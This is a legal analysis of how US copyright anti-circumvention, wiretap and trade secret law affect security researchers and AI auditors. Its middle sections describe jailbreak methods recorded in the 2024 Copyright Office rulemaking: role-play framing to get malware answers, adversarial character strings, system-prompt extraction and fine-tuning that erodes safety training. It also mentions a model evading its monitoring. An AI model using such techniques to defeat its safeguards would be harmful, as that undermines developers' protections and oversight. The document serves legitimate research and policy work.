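In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a music industry consortium, invited the public to try to defeat the watermarks it planned to put in recordings. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, led a team that reported defeating them. The team gave up the prize money because accepting it meant signing a confidentiality agreement. In April 2001, shortly before they were due to present their paper at a workshop in Pittsburgh, an executive of the Recording Industry Association of America warned them in a letter that publishing could expose them to action under the DMCA, and they withdrew the paper.

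Felten's team then asked a federal court in New Jersey to declare that they could publish. The industry replied that it had never intended to sue and dropped its objection, and the team presented the paper that August. In November the judge dismissed the case because he saw no live dispute. The letter had delayed the results by about four months, and researchers who received similar letters later had no ruling from the case to cite.

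In July 2001, FBI agents arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, in Las Vegas after he gave a talk on e-book security at DEF CON. He had helped write a program that removed copying and printing restrictions from Adobe's e-books, which his employer, ElcomSoft, sold online. Prosecutors relied on Section 1201's ban on circumvention tools. Adobe, which had complained to the FBI, withdrew its support for the prosecution a week later, but Sklyarov still spent about three weeks in custody and could not return to Russia until December, after he had agreed to testify.

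A jury in California acquitted ElcomSoft in December 2002. Jurors said afterwards that they thought the product was illegal but doubted that the company had meant to break the law. The acquittal therefore gives little reassurance to defendants in civil suits, where the plaintiff does not have to prove wilfulness. In August 2001, more than a year before the verdict, the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he had broken an Intel encryption scheme for digital video but would not publish the details, because he travelled to the United States and feared arrest or a lawsuit.

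In 2016 Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew Huang, an engineer, challenged Section 1201 as a violation of free speech. Green wanted to publish a book on security research that included code for bypassing locks. Huang wanted to distribute a device and its code, which would let people edit encrypted video. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled against them twice in *Green v. Department of Justice*. In 2022 it refused to block enforcement against them while the case continued, reasoning in Huang's case that the law targets what code does and not what it expresses. In 2024 it rejected their arguments that the section is invalid on its face and that the rulemaking is an unconstitutional licensing system for speech.

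The government did concede in Green's case that an academic book like his would not violate the ban on tools. That should reassure people who explain an attack in print, but it offers much less reassurance to someone who posts a ready-to-run program.

### How the security research exemption grew

Researchers have had more success in the rulemaking than in court. In 2005 J. Alex Halderman, then a graduate student at Princeton, found that copy-protection software on Sony BMG music discs left buyers' computers open to attack. He held back the finding for several weeks while he consulted lawyers about the DMCA, and buyers remained exposed during that time. The following year the Librarian exempted security testing of such discs, but not of other products.

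A general exemption for good-faith security research followed in 2015. It covered consumer devices, voting machines, motor vehicles and implantable medical devices not used in patient care. Researchers had to wait a year before relying on it, except for work on voting machines. They also had to acquire the device lawfully, work in a "controlled" environment designed to avoid harm, and break no other law. Under that last condition, a researcher who broke an unrelated law could also lose the exemption.

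In 2018 the Librarian, Carla Hayden, dropped the list of devices and the word "controlled". She also extended the exemption to computers and networks that researchers test with the owner's or operator's permission. In 2021 she replaced the condition about other laws with a warning that the exemption is no defence to liability under them.

She kept several conditions. Researchers must still work on a lawfully acquired device or with permission, act solely for good-faith research, and design the work to avoid harm. They must use the results primarily to promote security or safety and must not facilitate copyright infringement. These conditions mostly concern how people test, and they address the worry about bystanders fairly well.

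The conditions of the security research exemption fit AI testing less well than conventional security research. An evaluator who sends prompts to a hosted model does not own the machine it runs on and often lacks the company's permission for the test. The exemption also covers only the search for a "security flaw or vulnerability", so it may not protect research on racial bias. The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy borrowed that wording and may have the same gap.

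### The request for an AI exemption

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to bypass access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) contains the arguments that followed and the recommendation of the Register, Shira Perlmutter. HackerOne, which connects businesses with security researchers, supported the petition, as did the advocacy group Hacking Policy Council and the policy firm OpenPolicy. They asked for a broader exemption that would cover research into discrimination, sexual imagery, copyright infringement and other harmful output. A group of academics, including several who had worked with Longpre on his safe harbour proposal, suggested the term "trustworthiness" research.

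The Justice Department's computer crime section strongly supported the research in a letter, though it did not draft an exemption. The section compared work on bias and harmful output to computer security research and said such work could serve "a similar, critical, role". Senator Mark Warner also wrote to stress the value of this research.

NTIA's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024) went further and proposed wording that would have exempted "good-faith testing or investigation of bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs". The proposal kept the security exemption's conditions about avoiding harm and using the results, but left out the requirement of lawful acquisition or permission. The agency reasoned that an exemption with that requirement would not have covered most of the research in question, which took place on other people's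 systems without their authorisation.

Three sets of opponents filed comments, and none was an AI developer. The bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs worried that an exemption for AI systems might let people break that encryption, because manufacturers were putting AI into players and televisions. ACT, an association of app developers, feared damage to "all software markets". A coalition that included the film, music and video game industries argued that supporters had not identified any lock that researchers needed to break. It said the real obstacle was the AI companies' contracts, which the Copyright Office had no power to change. It also objected to using the rulemaking as a "back-door mechanism to create new law" while legislators were still working on AI.

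The fear about discs was a reasonable objection to the broad wording, and Perlmutter dealt with it by considering only programs that form part of generative AI systems offered as online services. She narrowed the proposal this way because nearly all the evidence concerned services such as ChatGPT and Midjourney. Researchers also studied downloadable models, such as Meta's Llama 2, but the supporters had not shown that Section 1201 hindered that work.

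### The Register's reasoning, technique by technique

Perlmutter agreed with the supporters that some of the programs in an AI service were probably under copyright, that the research was valuable, and that it was probably fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works. But she recommended refusing the exemption because Section 1201 did not appear to prohibit what the researchers were doing.

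Perlmutter first considered researchers who described opening a new account after a ban, with a different card and phone number, or borrowing a colleague's account. She agreed that a login system is a classic access control and said hacking one could violate Section 1201. But a researcher with a new account enters valid credentials, and the system checks them as designed. Most trial courts have held that using valid credentials without permission is not circumvention. She added in a footnote that she was not endorsing the practice.

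Rate limits cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. Perlmutter doubted that they are access controls, because they require users to wait, not to supply anything. One technique in the record, backoff, involves waiting longer after each error message. OpenAI's own documentation explained how to do it, so she regarded it as closer to obeying the limit than evading it. Researchers might also change the internet address their requests come from. She thought this was probably not circumvention either, though she described the evidence as thin.

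Perlmutter's analysis of safeguards has mattered most for red-teaming. Developers use filters that screen prompts and answers, hidden instructions added to the user's text, and further training that makes a model less likely to produce harmful output. In her view, none of these requires the user to supply particular information or carry out a process to gain access. A nearly infinite variety of prompts will pass the filters, and the line between permitted and forbidden prompts is often unclear.

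She doubted that a jailbreak prompt would circumvent safeguards even if they were access controls. In one example from the record, a chatbot refused a question about malware but answered it when the researchers framed it as a role-play. The prompt defeats the purpose of the safeguard, but it disables nothing, and the system processes it like any other prompt. The example closest to traditional circumvention was a string of seemingly random characters that researchers add to a forbidden request to make the model comply. She was not persuaded that this differed from a cleverly worded prompt.

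The academics had also mentioned fine-tuning, or training a model further on one's own data, which can weaken the model's safety training. But researchers had found that fine-tuning on harmless data can do this by accident, and Perlmutter thought a safeguard that fails so easily was unlikely to count as an effective control.

Perlmutter then looked for evidence that the law had stopped anyone. One research team had left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiments partly because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspension. Midjourney had banned Reid Southen, an artist who showed that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too. Perlmutter concluded that the companies' control of their own platforms had caused these difficulties. She noted that an exemption would not have restored the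 accounts, quoting the academics' own statement that legal safe harbours do not prevent suspensions.

Perlmutter's standard of proof is harder to accept than her reading of the statute. NTIA accepted the researchers' statements that legal uncertainty was deterring them, but Perlmutter called those statements vague because they named no abandoned project. People rarely publish papers about research they decided not to do, and someone like Southen, who carried on, is poor evidence about those who stopped. She said that specific examples of threats were not strictly necessary, but their absence counted against the petition because she saw little objective reason for the fear.

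Even with better evidence, Perlmutter would still have had reservations about NTIA's text. Earlier exemptions covered works and devices that people had obtained lawfully, while this one would have applied mainly to servers that researchers had no legal right to use. Running a large model costs money, and heavy unauthorised testing might make it harder for a company to offer free or cheap access to everyone else.

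### What researchers gained from the refusal

Exempting researchers who write jailbreak prompts would have implied that writing them is otherwise illegal, and anyone outside the exemption's terms would look guilty. Perlmutter cited this danger as a reason to refuse. The ban on tools also poses a risk, because many red-teamers publish software that generates jailbreak prompts automatically. If a model's safeguards were access controls, that software could be illegal under the ban, and the Librarian would have no power to exempt it.

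NTIA asked the Copyright Office, if it refused the exemption, to say explicitly which techniques fell outside Section 1201. Perlmutter largely did so, and Hayden adopted her recommendations in October 2024. A researcher who receives a letter alleging circumvention can now cite a detailed analysis by the government's specialists in reply. For an ordinary jailbreak, that analysis may be more useful than an exemption with several conditions.

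Perlmutter's reading of the statute is still weaker than an exemption in one respect, because it is an opinion that courts may reject. An exemption is a regulation that removes liability under the ban on the act of circumvention. She also hedged her reading heavily, with phrases such as "on this record" and "unlikely". A company suing in California could cite *MDY v. Blizzard*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that software that detected automated players in *World of Warcraft* was an access control, and that a measure need not be strong to qualify. That ruling is in tension with the argument that AI safeguards fail to control access because so many prompts get through.

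NTIA disagreed with Perlmutter about jailbreak prompts that extract a model's system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users do not see and that many developers train the model not to reveal. The agency thought this extraction would be circumvention. It is a harder case than the role-play about malware because the safeguard protects an existing text, possibly a copyrighted one, and the researcher obtains it. Perlmutter replied only that jailbreak prompting as the record described it was unlikely to qualify. A cautious evaluator would treat extracting a system prompt as riskier than eliciting a forbidden answer.

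The refusal left a clearer gap for models that run on a user's device. Suppose a phone maker stores an AI model in encrypted form and a researcher decrypts it to test for racial bias. The statute lists decryption as an example of circumvention. The security research exemption would protect the researcher if they were looking for a security flaw, but probably not if they were looking for bias. NTIA had asked the Copyright Office to interpret "security flaw or vulnerability" to include at least some biased or harmful output. Perlmutter declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption and partly because the two kinds of research involved different uses.

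### Whether blocking scrapers counts as a lock

Auditors who study websites often need to collect thousands of pages automatically, so it matters whether anti-scraping measures count as access controls. Courts have reached different answers for different measures. In 2007, in Ticketmaster's case against a maker of ticket-buying software, a federal judge in California found that a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from machines, was probably an access control. Section 1201 covers measures that require the application of information to gain access, and solving a puzzle is easy to describe that way.

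Blocking particular internet addresses is harder to fit into the definition. Perlmutter relied on a 2016 ruling against CouponCabin, a website that had blocked all traffic from certain cloud companies and internet providers. The scrapers could still reach the site through other providers, so the judge held that the block did not effectively control access.

Many websites use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that automated visitors should leave alone, but the file cannot stop a program that ignores it. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim by Ziff Davis that OpenAI had circumvented the publisher's robots.txt files. The judge compared the files to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. A Pennsylvania judge had treated a robots.txt file as an access control in 2007, but the facts were unusual because the Internet Archive had set up its own system to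 block any page the file listed.

Google made a stronger claim in December 2025, when it sued SerpApi, a company that sells data from Google's search results. Google alleged that SerpApi had evaded SearchGuard, a system that sends a visitor's browser a challenge it must answer correctly. Such a system is much closer to the statutory definition than robots.txt, a text file that crawlers can ignore. Site owners have good reasons to use these systems, including the cost of serving automated traffic, but the systems also block researchers who want to check what a search engine shows people. An auditor who writes software to answer the challenge takes a greater risk under Section 1201 than one who ignores robots.txt.

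### The 2026 round and the problem of expiry

The next rulemaking is under way, and on October 28, 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office proposed to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The exemption for security research is among those it intends to renew (Gayed, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, 2026). Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

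The Office also grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions, together with the contested medical one, into ten classes. Its summary does not list them all, but the six that Gayed names concern captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair, and none is for AI research. First comments are due on December 7, 2026, opposition comments on February 22, 2027 and replies on March 22. The notice will benefit some AI researchers by confirming that the existing exemptions for text and data mining, within their limits, allow academics at nonprofit institutions to bypass locks when compiling training data.

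Exemptions that expire have some advantages. Congress could not have listed every lawful reason to open a digital lock in 1998, and the rulemaking has let officials add new ones as evidence appeared. The first round in 2000 produced two exemptions, and in 2024 Perlmutter recommended more than two dozen. Opponents also get a regular chance to show that an exemption has caused harm. The security research exemption probably became as broad as it is because cautious officials could start with a narrow version and then see that the feared damage did not occur.

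The burden falls mainly on the people who need protection, who have to gather evidence and file petitions. An exemption can lapse simply because nobody asks to keep it. In the 2024 round, no one petitioned to renew an exemption that let disabled players use alternative controllers with video games. Since 2018 the Office has had a quicker procedure for uncontested renewals, but opponents can force a full review. Medical device makers forced one in 2026, weeks after an appeals court upheld the dismissal of their lawsuit against the exemption under review.

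NTIA concluded in 2024 that the process may no longer be well suited to balancing the interests involved. It said that most people need help to open a lock, and that the ban on tools and services may prevent anyone from giving it. It also found that three years between rounds is too long for fast-moving technology. Petitions for the current round closed on August 24, 2026. If none of the ten classes covers AI research, evaluators who need an exemption would normally have to wait until October 2030, when exemptions from the following round would take effect.

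## Wiretap law: intercepted streams and secret recordings

An auditor who doesn't bypass any digital lock can still break the law by capturing a communication in transit to someone else, or by recording a conversation without telling the other participants. Congress passed the federal Wiretap Act in 1968 to protect telephone calls and private conversations from eavesdroppers, and extended it in 1986 to electronic communications such as email. The privacy interest behind the Act is strong because people speak less freely when a stranger may be listening, and because a recording made to expose one person often captures others who have done nothing wrong.

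### What the Act forbids and allows

The Act makes it a crime to intentionally intercept a wire, oral or electronic communication. Disclosing the contents and using them are separate offences if the person knows or has reason to know they were illegally intercepted. Each offence carries up to five years in prison. Victims can also sue, and a court can award them $10,000 or more even if they lost nothing.

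To "intercept" means to acquire the contents of a communication with a device. Courts generally require this to happen during transmission, so a person who opens someone's stored email is more likely to break a companion law, the Stored Communications Act. The definition is still very broad, because almost everything people read or watch online reaches them through a device. A list of more than twenty exceptions keeps ordinary internet use legal.

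Two exceptions matter most to auditors. A private person may record a communication if they are a party to it or if one of the parties has agreed beforehand, a rule called one-party consent. Anyone may also intercept an electronic communication if the system carrying it makes it "readily accessible to the general public".

One-party consent does not protect someone who records in order to commit a crime or a tort. It once also did not protect someone who recorded in order to commit "any other injurious act". In *Boddie v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1984), a federal appeals court let a jury decide whether journalists who had secretly recorded an interview meant to injure the woman they interviewed. Congress deleted the phrase in 1986 out of concern for the press. The deletion also helps auditors, because a company can easily describe an embarrassing audit as injurious.

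States can be stricter, and about a dozen, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, require everyone's consent for at least some recordings. California's law covers confidential conversations, and a separate section covers calls on mobile or cordless phones even if they aren't confidential. The law can also apply to recordings made in other states. In 2006 California's supreme court applied it to a brokerage whose Georgia office had recorded calls with clients in California.

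These laws also affect whistleblowers. An employee in San Francisco who secretly records managers discussing how to hide a dangerous test result risks a criminal charge and a lawsuit, while the same recording in New York would usually be legal. California lets people record secretly to gather evidence of certain serious crimes, such as bribery and violent felonies, but hiding a safety problem may not be one of them.

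### The streams Tim Burke recorded

The most important current test of the federal Act is the criminal case against Tim Burke, a journalist in Tampa, Florida, and former editor at the sports site Deadspin. In 2022 he recorded raw Fox News video feeds. One showed the rapper Ye making antisemitic remarks that Fox had cut from an interview with its host Tucker Carlson. Vice News and the watchdog group Media Matters published some of the material, according to Keys (2025), in *Ex-Deadspin editor Tim Burke loses bid to have criminal case dismissed*.

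The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) sets out how prosecutors think Burke got the feeds. In August 2022 he allegedly logged in to a streaming platform for broadcasters with a television network's username and password. Keys (2026) reports in *Alleged Fox News leaker arraigned under new indictment* that someone had accidentally published one set of credentials on a website linked to CBS News. Each device on the platform had a code of 9 to 16 characters, and a web address containing that code led to a low-resolution preview of whatever the device was sending. By mid-September Burke had allegedly saved 3,015 such addresses. Prosecutors say that he and Marco Gaudino used what they had collected to record live streams.

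Some of the footage was less newsworthy than the Ye interview. The indictment also lists a correspondent talking with several people off camera about their political views, and a host worrying about what a hurricane might do to his house. People have good reason to want wiretap law to protect such conversations.

FBI agents searched Burke's home and office in May 2023. They took nine computers, seven hard drives, four phones and four notebooks, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Florida journalist indicted on allegations of conspiracy, computer fraud, wiretapping*. In February 2024 a grand jury charged him with one count of conspiracy, six of hacking, five of interception and two of disclosure. Gaudino pleaded guilty to conspiracy and received five years' probation.

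Two of the six hacking counts concern a sports league's file server, and the other four concern the streaming platform. In those four, prosecutors alleged that Burke entered the platform to further the crime of wiretapping, so the wiretap theory also raises the maximum sentence for hacking.

The hacking counts look easier to prove. Burke admits using the password, and nobody had issued it to him. His best argument is that its owners had left it in public. A court may have to decide whether a published password still counts as a closed gate under *Van Buren*.

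### Who must prove that a stream was public

Burke's lawyers said the feeds were unencrypted and open to anyone with the right address. They argued that the indictment was defective because it did not allege that the streams were closed to the public. In April 2025 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle rejected that argument and let all 14 counts stand. She relied partly on a 1972 appeals decision that treated consent as an affirmative defence. On that reading, prosecutors had to show only that Burke intentionally acquired a communication with a device, and he would have to prove that an exception applied.

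His lawyers then argued that the Act, read this way, violated the First Amendment. Mizelle invited outside groups to advise her. One question in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) of May 21 was whether the main prohibition, without its exceptions, covers a person who watches a video on a streaming site.

In September she decided that it does, and changed her mind about the burden of proof. Her second *Order* (2025) identifies two dangers in the government's reading. Prosecutors could put someone on trial for streaming a YouTube video and make that person prove it was public. Investigators could also get a warrant to search the person's email and browsing history, because a possible defence does not usually defeat probable cause.

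The government replied that the Act does not restrict watching or listening, since an eye or ear is not a "device". Mizelle called the absurdity of this position "plain", because freedom of speech includes the right to receive what others publish. The government also cited an exclusion for equipment used in the ordinary course of business, but she read it as covering only telephone and telegraph equipment.

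She held that prosecutors must allege and prove that the accused was not a party to the communication and that the communication, if electronic, was not readily accessible to the public. Consent remained a defence. Because the indictment alleged neither, she dismissed the seven wiretap counts without prejudice, so the government could bring them again.

The same choice between an exclusion from the offence and an affirmative defence would have mattered to Josh Renaud in Missouri. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *U.S. v. Burke* argues that providing only a defence would let the government use the Act against reporting it disliked.

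On the other side, the accused usually knows best whether he was a party to a communication. Mizelle conceded this but gave it little weight because it is true of most crimes. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, also thought a special pleading rule unnecessary, although it urged her to keep press freedom in mind.

The government appealed. In July 2026 Burke's lawyers asked the appeals court to dismiss the appeal. Their *Appellee's Response in Opposition to the Government's Motion for a Further Extension* (2026) noted that prosecutors had promised to drop the appeal if the Solicitor General did not authorise it. Prosecutors dropped it on September 9. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Unopposed Motion to Dismiss Appeal* (2026) is 22 words long and gives no reason. The appeals court therefore never ruled on the burden of proof, and Mizelle's reading does not bind other judges.

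A grand jury returned a new 13-count indictment on October 8, 2026. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, it restores six wiretap counts and adds the missing allegations that Burke was not a party to the communications and that the system was not open to the public. The indictment also alleges that he had no prior consent. Prosecutors dropped the charge of disclosing the Ye interview but kept the one about the hurricane footage. Burke pleaded not guilty.

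In November, Burke's lawyers asked Mizelle to dismiss the wiretap counts permanently. They compared the feeds to an unlisted YouTube video and wrote that the facts "still describe a download from an open server" (Keys (2026), in *Fox News leaker seeks permanent end to wiretap case*). Apparently no ruling on the motion had been reported by early December. The Tracker lists the trial date as December 7, 2026. Burke has also sued the government over the search under the Privacy Protection Act, which restricts seizures of journalists' materials (Gosztola (2026), in *Journalist Under Prosecution Sues Government For Seizing His Work*).

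The 2025 ruling delayed prosecutors by a year but did not stop them from charging Burke again, because an indictment can meet the new requirement with a sentence or two. The ruling should help him more at trial, where prosecutors must prove those allegations beyond a reasonable doubt.

He may still lose. Mizelle described the public-access exception as covering what most ordinary Americans can reach, and a stream whose address contains a long generated code is hard to describe that way, particularly if he found the code by using someone else's login. The lack of encryption helps him, and he can argue that he was a party to the communication because the server sent the video to his computer at his request. Mizelle accepted that reasoning for ordinary public websites, but she has not applied it to his case. She also wrote that Congress may lawfully prohibit what he is accused of doing.

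### Publishing what someone else intercepted

Burke would be in a much stronger position if a stranger had recorded the feeds and sent them to him. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), an unknown person intercepted a mobile phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union during a pay dispute. One of them talked about blowing off the front porches of school board members. A local opponent of the union found a tape of the call in his mailbox and gave it to Fred Vopper, a radio host, who broadcast it. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the First Amendment protected the broadcast, even though Vopper had reason to know that the recording was illegal.

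The decision depended on three facts: Vopper had played no part in the interception, he had obtained the tape lawfully, and the conversation concerned a public matter. Two of the six justices in the majority wrote separately to stress that the ruling was narrow, partly because the call had raised a threat of violence. The Court also expressly left open whether the same protection covers trade secrets or purely private gossip. The trade secret question matters for AI because a leaked recording about a model's safety failures may also contain details of how the company trained it.

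Lower courts have disagreed mainly about who can use the principle in *Bartnicki*. In 2007 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, protected a woman who posted a video of police searching a man's home. She knew the man who had recorded it and had accepted it from him directly. That year the appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled against Representative Jim McDermott, who had given reporters an illegally recorded call between Republican leaders, because he had a duty as a member of the House ethics committee to keep the tape confidential. An AI company's employee with a similar duty might not be able to rely on *Bartnicki* either.

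Burke tried to rely on these cases, but Mizelle rejected the argument in her April 2025 ruling because the grand jury had found probable cause that he took part in the interception himself. For an auditor, receiving an unsolicited recording is fairly safe if it concerns a public matter, but asking an insider to make an illegal one, or supplying the tools, could count as taking part. Courts have not settled how much encouragement amounts to participation.

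### Filming police and recording in secret

People who make their own recordings have won some constitutional protection, mostly in cases about the police. In 2007 Simon Glik, a lawyer, used his phone to film officers arresting a man on Boston Common. They then arrested Glik under the Massachusetts wiretap law, which bans secret recording, although he held the phone in plain view. After a court dismissed the charges, he sued. In *Glik v. Cunniffe* (2011), the First Circuit held that he had a clearly established right to film police in a public place, and Boston later paid him $170,000.

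Illinois had a harsher law, which banned recording even a public conversation without everyone's consent and carried up to 15 years in prison if the person recorded was a police officer. The American Civil Liberties Union wanted to record officers openly as part of a police accountability programme. In *ACLU v. Alvarez* (2012), the Seventh Circuit ruled that the state probably could not apply its law to that programme. Judge Richard Posner dissented, partly because crime victims and informants who talk to officers in the street have a privacy interest.

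Secret recording is more contested. Project Veritas, a conservative group known for undercover videos, challenged Massachusetts and Oregon laws restricting it. In 2020 the First Circuit heard the Massachusetts case together with that of two Boston activists, and ruled that the state could not punish people for secretly recording police at work in public. The court dismissed Project Veritas's wider challenge, which also concerned other officials, as too speculative to decide.

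The group lost its Oregon case. Oregon requires people to tell everyone in most face-to-face conversations before recording, with exceptions that include openly recording police on duty. Three Ninth Circuit judges struck down the requirement in 2023, but a larger panel reversed that decision in January 2025. The majority reasoned that the law applies whatever the subject of a conversation, protects people from having their words recorded without their knowledge, and still lets reporters take notes or announce that they are recording. The dissenters thought the law did too much damage to undercover reporting.

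These cases are of limited help to auditors. They protect recordings of public officials, mainly police, and none recognises a general right to record a company's staff in secret. The Oregon decision will also make California's consent rules harder to challenge, because the same appeals court covers both states. Announcing a recording, which the majority treated as a modest burden, can spoil a test, because a salesperson who knows about the recording may stop giving the answer the auditor came to check.

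### Inspecting traffic and testing voice agents

To learn what an app sends to its maker, auditors often route a phone's traffic through a program that decrypts and logs it. If the auditor owns the phone and uses a test account, the federal Act should pose little risk, because the auditor is a party to the traffic or at least has one party's consent. The auditor's legal position is weaker if the log also captures a housemate's messages or a visitor talking near a smart speaker.

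State law is less certain. Some all-party consent states cover electronic communications as well as speech, and the app's maker has not agreed to the logging. In *Popa v. Harriet Carter Gifts* (2022), a case against companies that collected a shopper's data on a retail website, the Third Circuit held that Pennsylvania's law has no general exception for a person who receives a communication directly. No appellate court appears to have decided whether users who log traffic from their own phones need the app maker's consent. The wording could be read to require it, though it would be odd for a privacy law to stop people from finding out what their own phones reveal about them.

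Capturing traffic from other people's Wi-Fi is riskier. Between 2007 and 2010, Google's Street View cars collected about 600 gigabytes of data from unencrypted home and business networks, including parts of emails. Google argued that the Act treats unencrypted radio signals as readily accessible to the public. In *Joffe v. Google* (2013), the Ninth Circuit held that Wi-Fi data is not a "radio communication" under the Act and let the case continue. Google settled for $13 million before trial.

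A federal judge in Chicago had taken a more permissive view in 2012, letting a patent owner capture unencrypted Wi-Fi traffic from hotels and coffee shops. He reasoned that the public could do the same with cheap equipment. The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement. An auditor studying wireless security can avoid most of the risk by testing a network set up for the purpose, or by recording only network names and signal strengths, which are not the contents of anyone's communication.

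Suppose an evaluator in California phones a bank's AI voice agent 100 times to test whether it treats callers differently according to their accents, and records every call. Federal law allows this because the evaluator is a party to the calls. Under California law, the bank could argue that the evaluator also needed its consent, as the other party. The state allows damages of $5,000 per violation, or $500,000 for all the calls. If the bank announces that it records calls itself, it will have a harder time arguing that they are confidential. That may not help an evaluator using a mobile phone, however, because the state's separate section on mobile calls applies even if the call is not confidential.

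If the evaluator announced the recording at the start of each call, the AI agent would process the announcement along with the questions and might respond differently than it does to ordinary customers. Asking the bank for permission would warn it about the test. Written notes are lawful, but they are poor evidence of tone, hesitation or the exact words of a refusal.

Using an AI agent to make the calls adds another company to the conversation. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), customers who had phoned businesses such as Verizon sued Google, claiming that its AI had listened in while assisting the call centre. A federal judge in California let the claim proceed, reasoning that Google could be a third party to the calls if it was capable of using them for its own purposes. The company that supplies an evaluator's voice agent could face the same claim. The privacy interest is also stronger when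 a person answers the call than when a bank's software does. No appellate court appears to have decided whether an AI agent can consent to a recording on its owner's behalf, or whether a conversation between two AI agents can be confidential.

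## Trade secret law and confidentiality agreements

An employee who never records anyone can still be sued for disclosing what she learned at work, because the information may be a trade secret. States have long had their own trade secret laws, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) of 2016 gave companies a federal right to sue. Most companies also rely on contracts. A confidentiality agreement forbids someone to disclose certain information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is accurate and based on public facts.

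### What counts as a secret

Under the definitions in govinfo's *Title 18*, almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because it is unknown to others who could profit from it. Owners do not register trade secrets, so nobody checks a company's claim to have one until a court has to rule on it.

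Details of an AI model easily qualify as trade secrets, including its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Test results can qualify too, because a competitor who learns that an approach failed saves the cost of trying it. It is less clear whether information about safety incidents qualifies. A report on how a model evaded its monitoring may reveal how the monitoring works, which rivals could use. But keeping secret the mere fact that the incident happened is valuable mainly because customers and regulators would react badly, and it is doubtful that the statute protects that kind of value. An employee who wants to disclose that fact can't find out in advance whether it is a trade secret.

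Misappropriation includes acquiring a trade secret with reason to know that it was obtained by "improper means". It also includes disclosing or using a secret without consent, if the person got it improperly or under a duty to keep it confidential. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy. The typical defendant is therefore an employee who signed a confidentiality agreement, but a journalist or evaluator who asked her for a test report could also be a defendant.

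A court can award the owner's losses and the defendant's gains, and can add up to twice that amount if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious. The text published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, also contains a criminal offence punishable by up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors, unlike a company that sues, must show that the accused meant the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, which would be difficult with most whistleblowers.

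### Taking a product apart

Reverse engineering and independent discovery are not improper means, so someone who buys a device can dismantle it and publish what they find without breaking trade secret law. But the statute does not override contracts, so a buyer who accepted a licence that bans reverse engineering can still be sued for breaking it.

European law takes a similar position. Article 3 of the European Parliament and Council's trade secrets directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), allows people to observe, study, disassemble or test a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession. The directive's introduction adds that a contract can forbid reverse engineering, though other laws may limit such contracts.

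An evaluator who questions a public chatbot and records its answers is studying a product much as a buyer would. Extracting a chatbot's hidden text is riskier. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs a medical AI service, sued a rival, Pathway Medical, alleging that Pathway had posed as a medical professional and used crafted prompts to extract OpenEvidence's system prompt. The alleged pose may matter as much as the prompts, because the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret. An auditor who uses an invented account has less to fear if the account reveals only what the service shows every customer, because that information is unlikely to count as secret.

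### Sequoia's voting machines

After New Jersey's presidential primary on February 5, 2008, at least 37 voting machines made by Sequoia Voting Systems showed more votes in one party's primary than people who had voted in it. Sequoia blamed an unusual sequence of button presses by poll workers (Mark 2008, *N.J. Bows to Sequoia Pressure*). Union County officials asked two Princeton computer scientists, Edward Felten and Andrew Appel, to examine the machines. The recording industry had threatened Felten in 2001.

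Felten posted Sequoia's response in Princeton CITP's *Interesting Email from Sequoia* (2008). A vice president wrote that handing over the machines would break the county's licence, and that the company had hired lawyers to stop "any non-compliant analysis". He also promised to act against publication of the software or "its behavior". The two professors had not signed the licence, so the threat of a contract claim was effective mainly against the county. Four days after the email, New Jersey officials withdrew the request.

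The study went ahead only because plaintiffs already suing the state over paperless voting obtained a court order. Appel, Ginsburg and colleagues (2009) describe the terms in *The New Jersey Voting-machine Lawsuit and the AVC Advantage DRE Voting Machine*. Sequoia joined the case to defend its intellectual property, and the parties spent months negotiating a protective order, a confidentiality agreement that a court enforces. It allowed up to nine scientists to work for 30 days in a room at State Police headquarters, using computers that did not let them copy data to a USB drive. They found that an attacker could replace the machine's built-in software and steal votes without detection. They also concluded that only a software bug could explain the February totals. Sequoia asked the judge to redact many paragraphs of their report as trade secrets. She removed four paragraphs and some appendices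 until she could hold a full hearing.

The protective order gave Sequoia most of the secrecy it could reasonably want and still let the public learn about the flaws. But the examination took a lawsuit, a subpoena and six experts working for free, and a county clerk with a faulty machine has none of those. Studying an older version of the software had been easier. Appel bought five surplus machines that ran it from a county in North Carolina, and other researchers reverse-engineered them. Researchers can't do the same with an AI model that runs only on its developer's servers, because they can't buy a copy.

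### Theranos

Theranos, a Californian company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, claimed it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung joined soon after university and left in the spring of 2014, after less than a year. Shultz's grandfather, the former Secretary of State George Shultz, sat on the company's board.

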